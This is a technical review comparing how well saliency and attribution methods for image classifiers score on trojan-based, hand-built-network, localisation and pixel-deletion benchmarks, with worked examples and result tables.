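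Part of the vanilla gradient's lead may come from a software default. Casper and colleagues used the Captum library, which by default returns absolute values for the vanilla gradient but signed values for guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients. Suppose a map is zero outside the trigger and has equal numbers of +1 and −1 pixels inside it. Its correlation with the mask is 0, although every nonzero pixel is in the right place. Taking absolute values raises the correlation to 1. If Casper and colleagues kept the defaults, their scores may reflect the signs of the pixel values as much as their locations.

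Speckle also lowers a map's correlation with a solid square. Suppose a map's scores are absolute values of random draws from a normal distribution, twice as large on average inside the trigger as outside. The trigger covers 8 per cent of the image, so the correlation is about 0.31. A map with the same two averages but uniform scores within each region would have a correlation of 1. A fine-grained map can therefore contain a clear signal and still score low.

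Occlusion measures how covering part of an image changes the prediction, so it suits this task unusually well. The trigger is one compact patch, and covering enough of it should remove the reason for the wrong prediction. Casper and colleagues warn that the method works poorly for very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that act together.

The mask may also leave out part of the correct answer. Two of the four patch trojans work only on one kind of object. For instance, a green star makes the model label wallets as orangutans but is meant to have no effect on other objects. For such an image, a correct map should also highlight the wallet, which lies outside the mask.

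### When exact pixels count

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) reports a different ranking, based on trojans. Its benchmark, BackX, uses ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs. Some triggers are half-transparent watermarks, and others are invisible patterns that differ from image to image.

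BackX compares an image that contains the trigger with the same image without it. The two differ only at the altered pixels, so only those pixels can account for the change in output, whatever the network has learned. Yang and colleagues take the pixels with the highest scores and replace them with the matching pixels from the clean image:

$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x} \odot (1 - S) + x \odot S$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the image with the trigger, $x$ is the clean image, and $S$ is 1 at the pixels to be replaced and 0 elsewhere. With a good map, a few replacements are enough to stop the network from predicting the trojan's class. The test also measures recall, the share of trigger pixels among those selected, and how far the logits return to their clean-image values. Because the replacements come from a real photograph, this test avoids the black or grey holes that other tests leave.

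Gradient methods and methods that integrate gradients generally beat Grad-CAM and FullGrad, both of which build on coarse feature maps. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, and integration methods did best on GTSRB. SmoothGrad was among the best at locating the trigger, and Guided Grad-CAM did much better than Grad-CAM on all three data sets. With invisible triggers, the fine-grained methods again did very well, although the coarse ones stayed competitive.

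The way BackX counts pixels helps explain the ranking. A watermark's thin strokes might cover a quarter of the pixels in four cells of a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell has 1,024 pixels, so the strokes also cover 1,024 pixels. A coarse map that highlights exactly those four cells doesn't separate strokes from gaps. If only 1,024 pixels can be selected from it, about 256 of them will be stroke pixels, a recall of 25 per cent, while a fine-grained map could capture all the stroke pixels. The coarse map would be just as good for someone who only wants to know roughly where the watermark is.

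Yang and colleagues tuned the settings before the final comparison. They used absolute values for the gradient methods, which consistently improved their results, and explained probabilities with the coarse methods and logits with the others. This makes the comparison fairer than using a single setting for every method, but they chose the settings on the same benchmark they used for the comparison. They left out occlusion because it takes a lot of computation and they doubted its reliability, and they didn't test guided backpropagation on its own. The BackX results support the vanilla gradient over Grad-CAM, but they don't show whether fine-grained methods also beat occlusion.

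More visible triggers were not easier for the methods to locate. Zhou and colleagues found much the same with their planted marks, except for GradientSHAP with watermarks. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network can learn an obvious trigger without adjusting its weights very finely, so the trigger shows up less in the maps.

### A network with weights set by hand

Guided backpropagation gets its best result in AttributionLab, for which Zhang and colleagues designed both the network and the data. Each image in the main task has four patches, each with its own colour, on a dark grey background. Each pixel in a patch is equally likely to be coloured or background. The network counts the pixels of each colour and predicts the most common colour. Pixels of that colour therefore count for the prediction, pixels of the other colours count against it, and the background has no effect.

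To recognise a colour, the network first has to recognise single numbers. For whole-number inputs, the function

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. The difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x))$ is then 1 only if $x$ equals $N$. For $N = 5$, an input of 4 gives $0 - 0$, an input of 5 gives $1 - 0$, and an input of 6 gives $1 - 1$. A colour detector adds the results for red, green and blue, subtracts 2, and applies a ReLU, so it responds only when all three values match. Convolutions then add up the responses.

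One can work out guided backpropagation by hand in the simplest version of this network, where all the counting weights are 1. The signal from the orange logit reaches the orange detector at every pixel. If the pixel is orange, the detector is on and passes the signal back to it; otherwise the detector is off and blocks the signal. The map is therefore positive on every orange pixel and zero everywhere else, which is the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues explained the probability instead of the logit, which also sends a negative signal towards pixels of the other colours. Guided backpropagation drops that negative signal at the first ReLU, so the map still shows only the winning colour.

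The vanilla gradient would do equally well in this simple version, though Zhang and colleagues did not test it. The gradient of the probability would even mark the other colours as negative. The design removes most of the reasons why a trained classifier's gradient map looks noisy, because each detector is on for exactly the right pixels, while the filters of a trained network respond to other pixels too.

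To score the maps, Zhang and colleagues used versions of precision and recall for continuous scores. With $a_j$ as the scaled attribution of pixel $j$ and $g_j$ as the correct value,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

The F1 score combines precision and recall as $2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$. The ranking below counts only pixels of the winning colour as correct. The other columns rank the same methods with three tests that alter the image: insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, which removes random sets of pixels much as μFidelity does. IBA restricts the information that passes through a middle layer, ExPerturb searches for a small region that preserves the output, and DeepSHAP is related to DeepLIFT.

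| Method | F1 | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| IBA | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| ExPerturb | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Guided backpropagation ranks third by F1 score, and Grad-CAM ranks last. The pixel-level target makes it almost impossible for Grad-CAM to score well. Only about half the pixels in a patch are coloured, so a map that covers the patch perfectly has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. If stretching the map to full size doubles the area it covers, precision falls to 0.25 and F1 to 0.4. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and when they smoothed the target to allow for coarse maps, Grad-CAM passed their threshold of 0.5.

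LIME and IBA took the first two places, and neither scores pixels separately, so this result doesn't show that fine-grained methods generally beat coarse ones. LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same score, and its results depended heavily on how well the segments matched the patches. Integrated Gradients and occlusion depended just as heavily on the colour used to represent missing information. Both failed the 0.5 threshold when that colour was black and passed when it was the true background, a dark grey that looks almost the same.

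Guided backpropagation's rank also depends on the correct answer leaving out evidence against the class. When another version of the experiment included the pixels of all four colours in the correct answer, guided backpropagation fell to sixth of eight methods, one place behind Grad-CAM.

A second hand-built network counts the white pixels in black-and-white images and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Guided backpropagation again ranked above Grad-CAM, but this time it also highlighted black pixels inside the patches. This happens because a unit in the counting layers that adds up a small window sends the same signal back to every pixel in it, black or white. Windows with no white pixels add up to zero, so their ReLUs are off and the background stays dark. Turning a highlighted black pixel white would raise the count, so the map correctly shows sensitivity, even though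 the black pixels contributed nothing to the count. Integrated Gradients, which multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from black, gave almost perfect maps.

### Agreement with tests that alter the image

Zhang and colleagues also used AttributionLab to check the insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N tests. Trained networks can behave unpredictably on images unlike their training data. They imitated this by giving the colour-counting network extra channels that respond only to colours outside its planned set and feed into the counts through random connections. The three tests replace pixels with black, which is outside that set, so the output can change even if the replaced pixel was irrelevant background.

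They report that the F1 ranking had a correlation of 0.02 with insertion, 0.47 with deletion and 0.65 with Sensitivity-N. Without the extra channels, the correlations were 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. They conclude that tests that alter the image are unreliable when it contains values the network has not seen.

The published correlations don't match the published ranks, though. Spearman's formula for eight methods is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (8 \cdot 63)$, where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. For F1 and insertion in the table above, the squared differences add up to 114, which gives −0.36 instead of 0.02. The same calculation for the other columns, and for the ranks without the extra channels, gives:

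| | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| With extra channels, as published | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| With extra channels, from the ranks | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Without them, as published | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Without them, from the ranks | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Agreement is better without the extra channels in both sets of numbers, so the general conclusion holds. But the three tests' order of reliability differs between the two sets. Without the extra channels, Sensitivity-N is the most reliable by the published correlations and the least reliable by the ranks.

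The correct answer also differs between the two sets of ranks. It is only the winning colour with the extra channels and all four colours without them, so some of the improvement may come from this change. With only eight methods, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would have a standard error of about 0.38, so even 0.65 could easily be chance.

In the black-and-white task, F1 correlated almost perfectly with all three tests (0.94, 0.98 and 1.00), and these correlations do match the ranks. But Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the tests, because removing 30 white pixels leaves the remainder unchanged. They removed one pixel at a time and counted how often the output changed, which amounts to counting white pixels. The adapted tests therefore measure nearly the same thing as the correct answer, so their agreement with it isn't evidence that ordinary deletion tests are reliable.

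## Tests of whether the map falls on the target

Localisation tests use an ordinary trained classifier and photographs in which people have marked the object, so they need no planted feature or specially built network. A map scores well if its high values lie on the marked object. Vanilla gradients and guided backpropagation tend to score badly, often barely better than chance. Coarse methods score higher, but part of the gap is due to where researchers usually compute the maps (at a late layer for coarse maps and at the pixels for fine-grained ones) rather than to the quality of the maps.

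### Three ways to score a map

The pointing game, which Jianming Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses only the highest-scoring pixel. If that pixel lies on the object, the map counts as a hit, and a method's result is its share of hits over many images. The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map. It adds up the positive scores on the object and divides them by all the positive scores:

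$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} A^+_i}{\sum_i A^+_i}, \qquad A^+_i = \max(A_i, 0)$$

where $A_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $B$ is the object's outline or a box around it.

The two can disagree. Take an image of 16 pixels in which the object covers four:

| Scores on the object | Scores on the background | Pointing game | Energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | twelve pixels at 1 | hit | 8/20 = 0.40 |
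| 4, 4, 4, 4 | one pixel at 5, eleven at 0 | miss | 16/21 = 0.76 |

One stray pixel can decide the result of the pointing game, while faint scores across the background lower the energy-based score. Chance level is 0.25 for both in this example because the object covers a quarter of the image. It rises with object size, so scores from different image datasets aren't directly comparable.

The grid test does away with outlines. It tiles photographs of different classes into one large image, computes a map for the class of one photograph, and measures how much of the positive attribution falls in that photograph's cell. For an $n \times n$ grid, the score of cell $i$ is

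$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+_p}{\sum_{j=1}^{n^2}\sum_{p \in \text{cell } j} A^+_p}$$

If the four cells of a 2-by-2 grid have totals of positive attribution of 30, 25, 25 and 20, and the first cell is the target, the score is 0.30. A uniform map scores 0.25, and a perfect map scores 1.

The formula ignores negative scores, which matters for signed maps. Suppose the pixels in the target cell alternate between +11 and −9, and those in the other three cells between +9 and −11. Only the target cell has a positive sum, but the map's score is $11/(11 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 0.29$, close to chance.

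### When the object is not the reason

All these tests assume that the evidence for a class lies on the target, but a classifier might recognise boats by the water around them. A faithful map would then highlight the water, miss in the pointing game and get a low energy-based score, while a map that outlined the boat would do well on both. Yang and Kim's scene classifiers are a real example, since the pasted dog was the most conspicuous object in the picture but had little effect on the model's output.

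So a low score may mean either that the map is wrong or that the model uses the background. High scores are ambiguous too, because in the study by Kapishnikov and colleagues, an edge detector that didn't use the network scored close to the vanilla gradient on ImageNet.

Grid tests reduce the problem, because the water is in the same cell as the boat and counts as correct. An early version shows that they don't remove it. In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) made mosaics from two photographs of the target class and two of other classes, in random positions. Their Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target photographs, so chance level is 0.5. To check the score, they applied Grad-CAM to a network trained to tell cats from dogs. The score averaged 0.94 with the trained weights and 0.49 with random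 ones.

They compared six methods on twelve combinations of network and data set. These are five of the twelve (MIT67 is a collection of indoor scenes):

| Data set and network | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
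| Cats and dogs, VGG16 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| MIT67, ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Arias-Duart and colleagues call SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients quasi-random, which is a little harsh for the ImageNet networks. The scores there are averages over 10,000 mosaics, with standard errors of about 0.001, so even 0.54 is reliably above chance, though only slightly. The study didn't include vanilla gradients or guided backpropagation. The closest method it tested is SmoothGrad, which averages vanilla gradients.

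Even with mosaics, a single score reflects both the attribution method and the model. Arias-Duart and colleagues used Grad-CAM to explain "peacock" for a mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, and some of the attribution fell on an iguana's head. The iguana has a round scale on its jowl that resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. This mosaic scored 0.49, compared with 0.82 for one in which the scale was hardly visible. If the network takes the scale for an eyespot, the map is right despite its low score. The researchers sensibly recommend using low scores to find such biases in a model.

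### Cutting the cells apart

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele devised a test in which some attributions must be wrong, whatever the network has learned. Their 2023 paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extends the comparison from two networks to seven. They used 2-by-2 grids of ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, and computed 2,000 maps per method for each of three tests.

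The first test, the grid pointing game (GridPG), is the ordinary grid test with four different classes. The convolutional layers process the whole grid, the classifying layers are applied at every position of the resulting feature maps, and each logit is the average over all positions. Every cell can therefore affect every logit. In one grid, two cells showed dogs of different breeds, and the features of one dog raised the logit for the other's breed, so attribution on the "wrong" dog may be faithful.

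DiFull, short for "fully disconnected", prevents this by processing each photograph separately and giving each its own classification head, the part of the network that turns features into logits. The head for the top left photograph gets no input from the other three, so changing their pixels cannot change its logits, and any attribution to them is an error. Painting the other cells grey would not guarantee this, because the network can still respond to a grey patch. DiFull grids also show the same class in the top left and bottom right cells, so a method that highlights everything resembling the class, whether or not it affects the logit, will put scores in both.

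DiPart is a less artificial version of DiFull. It keeps the separate heads but lets the convolutional layers process the whole grid, so a head can still receive a little information from neighboring cells. Its results were very similar to DiFull's.

Rao and colleagues report the scores in box plots and prose. "Final" means the last convolutional layer. The DiFull results for Grad-CAM and occlusion show the same difference between pixels and features.

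| Method | GridPG, input | GridPG, final | DiFull, input | DiFull, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | near chance | at or slightly above chance | near perfect | near perfect |
| Guided backpropagation | near chance | at or slightly above chance | near perfect | near perfect |
| Integrated Gradients | near chance | very good, like Grad-CAM | near perfect | near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | very poor | very good | very poor | worse than on GridPG |
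| Occlusion | good for about half the grids | considerably better | near perfect | slightly lower |

A map that scores near chance can still contain some signal. Rao and colleagues took absolute values for vanilla gradients and guided backpropagation, so the score is the target cell's share of the map's total magnitude. If the gradients in the target cell were twice as large as in each of the other three cells, the score would be only $2/(2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.40$.

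The gradient methods get near-perfect DiFull scores because of how the test is designed. No signal can travel back from a head to a photograph that isn't connected to it, so the derivative there is exactly zero. Guided backpropagation passes for the same reason, although its maps barely depend on the class. Rao and colleagues therefore treat passing DiFull as necessary but not sufficient for a good method. The test doesn't check where attributions fall inside the cell, so random numbers confined to the right cell would score 1.

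Grad-CAM fails because it averages the derivatives over all positions before multiplying them by the feature map. Suppose the last layer has one feature map that responds to dogs, with one position per cell and the values 6, 0, 0 and 6, and the top left head's logit equals the first value. The derivatives are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, so Input×Gradient correctly gives 6, 0, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to ¼ and gives 1.5, 0, 0 and 1.5, which puts half of its attribution on a dog that can't affect the logit.

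How much this matters depends on the network. In a ResNet, the layer after the last feature map averages over all positions, so the derivative is the same at every position and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. In a VGG network, the fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, so averaging the derivative discards information. Rao and colleagues suggest that the problem could matter in practice for models that learn to rely on a fixed region of the image.

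### The same depth for every method

The main result is the difference between the "input" and "final" columns. Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while a vanilla gradient map covers the entire network. Rao and colleagues consider it much easier to explain the last few layers. Late features should also localise better because they respond to larger parts of objects.

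To compare methods at the same depth, they split the network into two parts,

$$f = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}},$$

and apply each attribution method only to $f_{\text{explain}}$, as if the features that come out of $f_{\text{pre}}$ were the input. If $f_{\text{pre}}$ does nothing, the map is at the pixels. If it contains all the convolutional layers, the map has the resolution of Grad-CAM.

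On GridPG, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient localised about as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. At the input pixels, Grad-CAM did worse than both. It highlighted edges in all four cells, and its median score on the VGG networks was below that of a uniform map. Across the seven networks (two VGGs, two ResNets, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet), Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient scored steadily higher at deeper layers, while Grad-CAM scored poorly until near the last layer.

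For some of these networks, one can show that the methods must agree. In a ResNet, the logit is a weighted average of the last feature maps, $S = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k \sum_{ij} A^k_{ij}$ plus a constant, where $Z$ is the number of positions. The derivative with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w_k/Z$ at every position. Multiplying by the activations and adding up the feature maps gives

$$\sum_k A^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij},$$

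which is the Grad-CAM map before its ReLU. The localisation score drops negative values anyway, so Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM get the same score, apart from small effects of stretching the map. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero activations gives the same result again, because this part of the network is linear.

To see what happens to the vanilla gradient, suppose there are two feature maps with one position per cell and weights $w = (2, -1)$, with the first cell as the target.

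| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Score of cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature map | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Second feature map | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | |
| Vanilla gradient, absolute values added up | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.75 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The vanilla gradient is the same in every cell, whatever the photographs show. So is guided backpropagation, because no ReLU lies between this layer and the logit. Rao and colleagues report constant scores for both methods at this layer of ResNet18 and give the same reason. Only the activations contain information about location, and the vanilla gradient leaves them out, while the other methods multiply by them. Without that multiplication, Grad-CAM would also score 0.25.

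The VGG networks are therefore the better test, because their fully connected layers contain ReLUs, so the methods can give different results. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient still did about as well as Grad-CAM on these networks. The vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation gave very noisy maps that were only slightly stronger in the correct cell, with a checkerboard pattern from the max-pooling after the last convolution.

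The experiment suggests that the usual gap between Grad-CAM and both Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient comes mostly from the choice of layer. Vanilla gradients and guided backpropagation still score lower than Grad-CAM at a late layer, because they don't account for how strongly a feature is present. However, a final-layer map is as coarse as Grad-CAM's and explains only a small part of the network. Rao and colleagues describe the choice of layer as a trade-off for the user to settle.

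### A fine-grained method that localises well

One method in the 2023 comparison, LRP with the $z^+$-rule in nearly all the convolutional layers, scored highly on GridPG even at the pixel level. The $z^+$-rule passes scores back in proportion to positive contributions only.

This seems at odds with the finding by Sixt and colleagues that the $z^+$-rule makes maps for different classes converge. Rao and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. In the fully connected layers, this version of LRP uses a different rule, which keeps negative contributions and localises about as well as Input×Gradient. The $z^+$-rule then preserves the sign of those scores down to the pixels. The test measures only the total in each cell, and at the input these totals largely reflect the map at the last layer. When Rao and colleagues varied how strongly a rule favoured positive contributions, a weak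 preference gave poor scores at the input and a strong one gave high scores.

Guided backpropagation also discards negative signals but gets no such benefit. In a ResNet, it starts from a signal that is the same in all four cells, so it has no good final-layer map to propagate back through the earlier layers.

LRP can also be wrong despite its high scores. Rao and colleagues added a layer to a DiFull network with two extra units that collect the activations from the disconnected cells, one with a positive sign and one with a negative. The two cancel, so the network's output stays the same. The $z^+$-rule propagates attribution only through the positive unit, which shifts nearly all the attribution to cells that have no influence on the output.

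### Smoothing the map

Blurring finished pixel-level maps is a much simpler change that also raises their scores. Rao and colleagues blurred maps from Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient with a Gaussian kernel of $K$ by $K$ pixels and a standard deviation of $K/4$. On VGG11, larger kernels gave better GridPG scores. With $K = 257$, Integrated Gradients at the input outperformed Grad-CAM at the final layer. DiFull scores fell slightly, because blurring moves some attribution across the borders between cells.

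The earlier example of alternating scores shows why this can work. Averaging neighbouring pixels turns +11 and −9 in the target cell into +1, and +9 and −11 in the other cells into −1, which raises the score from 0.29 to 1. A noisy map can have the right sum in each region even when positive pixels are everywhere. Rao and colleagues give a similar reason for Input×Gradient, whose products add up to the logit, apart from the effect of biases. If the network mostly combines nearby pixels, a local average roughly summarises what that part of the image contributes.

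Smoothing helps only if positive and negative scores can cancel. This comparison uses absolute-value maps for the vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation. In such a map, every cell of the example averages 10, and smoothing leaves the score at 0.25. Rao and colleagues didn't smooth those two methods. Filtering did help the vanilla gradient in the insertion and deletion tests by Muzellec and colleagues, but those tests depend on the order of the pixels, not on regional totals.

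Smoothing Input×Gradient did not systematically improve its results on ResNet18 and ResNet152, which both use batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause, because it centres values around zero. The sign of a value then no longer shows whether a feature is present, and the biases carry that information instead. They tested a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation and again found no systematic improvement. Because only this part of the architecture changed, the result is good evidence that batch normalisation matters, but it doesn't confirm the explanation about signs and biases.

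Integrated Gradients also improved on the ResNets. A likely reason is that it satisfies completeness whether or not the network has biases.

The GridPG scores of individual cells support the same conclusion. Rao and colleagues computed the rank correlation between Grad-CAM's scores at the final layer and the smoothed methods' scores at the input. The correlation is high if Grad-CAM and a smoothed method succeed and fail on the same cells.

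| Method and network | No smoothing | $K = 17$ | $K = 65$ | $K = 129$ | $K = 257$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Input×Gradient, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Input×Gradient, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

On VGG19, smoothed Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM largely fail on the same cells. Some of those failures may occur because the network itself uses features in another cell.

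Smoothing also beat SmoothGrad when both started from Integrated Gradients, and it needs no extra passes through the network. But the grids are 448 pixels wide, and a 257-pixel kernel has a standard deviation of 64 pixels. Each Grad-CAM value covers a square only 16 pixels wide in a VGG network and 32 in a ResNet, so maps smoothed enough to match Grad-CAM no longer show useful fine detail.

### Scores on a vision transformer

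*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) includes recent scores for vanilla gradients, though they are not its main purpose. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players choose paths from the logit down to the pixels, and a path switches players whenever it crosses a negative weight. The vanilla gradient is the total weight of paths that end with one player minus the total for the other. In the worked example with input $(3, 1)$, the paths to $x_1$ have a positive weight of 1 and a negative weight of 2, so the derivative is −1. Changing the players' strategies produces other attribution methods, including the Routing Game, which is equivalent to a form of LRP at its default settings.

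The main comparison uses ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and 565 test photographs from 50 classes of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. The scores are the pointing game, the share of attribution inside the outline (an energy-based score), and the share of the highest-scoring pixels inside the outline. KernelSHAP is a coarse method that hides groups of neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.

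| Method | Pointing game | Share of attribution on the object | Share of top pixels on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.361 | 0.411 | 0.386 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.706 | 0.517 | 0.675 |
| LRP, best version | 0.873 | 0.644 | 0.816 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.565 | 0.823 |
| Routing Game, tuned | 0.825 | 0.711 | 0.788 |

The vanilla gradient ranks last in every column. Its highest-scoring pixel lands on the object in 36 per cent of the images, compared with 41 per cent for a pixel drawn at random with probability proportional to its score, so the peak is no better a guide than the rest of the map. SmoothGrad nearly doubles the pointing score but raises the share of attribution on the object by only a quarter, as expected if averaging mainly removes isolated extreme pixels.

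KernelSHAP's score of 0.961 depends on how the test treats ties. All pixels in a superpixel have the same score, so a whole patch ties for the highest score, and the test counted a hit if any pixel in that patch was on the object. When the test instead drew one pixel from the patch, KernelSHAP scored below a variant of the Routing Game that had scored 0.855.

Tuning also favours some methods. *Playing the Network Backward* reports a search over 2,021 configurations on 50 validation images, and its comparison uses the configuration of each method that localised best. SmoothGrad could benefit from this, but the vanilla gradient has no settings to tune.

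On two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, its relatives and methods that alter the input scored highest on the pointing game and the top-pixel measure. The tuned Routing Game had the largest share of attribution on the object, 0.685 on VGG-16 and 0.719 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.613 and 0.711 for the best versions of LRP.

On ViT-B/16, the tuned Routing Game put more attribution on the object than any older method, but a version of LRP designed for transformers scored better on a deletion test of faithfulness. Changing a setting so that the Routing Game concentrated less on the dominant paths lowered the share of attribution on the object from 0.723 to 0.461, and the maps began to show surroundings that the network had used. *Playing the Network Backward* warns that sharper maps can leave out this kind of evidence.

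## Tests that delete pixels or retrain the model

A localisation test compares a map with an outline that a person drew, whereas a deletion test removes the parts of the image that the map marks as important and records how far the network's class score falls. A deletion test works for any classifier and needs neither outlines nor planted features. The vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation often do poorly on deletion tests too. But the tests disagree with one another, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of the methods, and the size of the change they make to the image strongly affects which method scores best.

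### Insertion and deletion curves

A deletion test sorts the pixels by attribution, replaces the top few per cent with a neutral colour, runs the network, and repeats this with more and more pixels. Gevaert and colleagues define the result as the average score over $L$ steps:

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} S_c(x_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the image without its $k$ highest-scoring pixels. Many papers use the probability instead of the logit, which keeps the average between 0 and 1. A low average is good for deletion. Insertion puts the pixels back into a blank or blurred image in the same order, so a high average is good.

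The two tests reward different things. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if at least one of the dog's eyes is visible, 0.5 if only the snout is, and 0.1 otherwise. The image has four patches, and two maps rank them differently:

| Ranking | Probability during deletion | Deletion | Probability during insertion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left eye, right eye, snout, grass | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |
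| left eye, snout, grass, right eye | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |

The two maps score the same on insertion because one eye is enough for the prediction, but the first map scores better on deletion because the prediction doesn't change until both eyes are gone.

Papers often report the insertion score minus the deletion score. For a random pixel order, this difference is about zero, because inserting pixels in one order produces the same images as deleting them in the reverse order, and the reverse of a random order is also random.

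*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for two versions of ResNet-101. One comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and the other was trained on class labels in the usual way. The scores below are for ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. HSIC, like RISE, masks parts of the image, and IGOS++ optimises a mask using gradients.

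| Method | CLIP, insertion | CLIP, deletion | Supervised, insertion | Supervised, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.339 | 0.210 | 0.466 | 0.375 |
| IGOS++ | 0.259 | 0.193 | 0.484 | 0.356 |
| HSIC | 0.434 | 0.116 | 0.625 | 0.227 |
| RISE | 0.450 | 0.111 | 0.622 | 0.248 |
| Greedy search | 0.668 | 0.046 | 0.841 | 0.130 |

The vanilla gradient is well above chance, with differences of 0.13 and 0.09, but RISE reaches 0.34 and 0.37. Greedy search scores far higher than both. It divides the image into about 64 regions and repeatedly adds the region that raises the class probability most, which takes about 4,080 runs of the network per image. Greedy search optimizes nearly the same quantity that the insertion test measures, so its lead isn't independent evidence of faithfulness, but it does show how much higher scores can go.

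There may be no single ranking that is best at every step of these curves. On 100 images and a different CLIP network, Gu and colleagues searched separately for the best set of four regions and the best set of six. Only 43 per cent of the four most important regions in the larger set were also in the smaller set. The search involves random sampling, so part of the mismatch may be chance. But an attribution map gives only one order, and a region's usefulness can depend on which others it is combined with.

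Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, compare the vanilla gradient with other fine-grained methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their own method, Reveal-IG, is a relative of Integrated Gradients that starts from pure noise and gradually narrows the noise around the image. They report insertion minus deletion, once with pixels ranked by absolute score and once by positive score only:

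| Method | ResNet-50, absolute | ResNet-50, positive | ViT-B/16, absolute | ViT-B/16, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.073 | 0.021 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | 0.326 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.164 | 0.209 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.225 | 0.243 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.366 | 0.269 |
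| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.377 | 0.495 |

The vanilla gradient comes last in every column. SmoothGrad does well with absolute scores and badly with positive ones, which fits Smilkov and colleagues' point that a gradient's sign depends on context in photographs.

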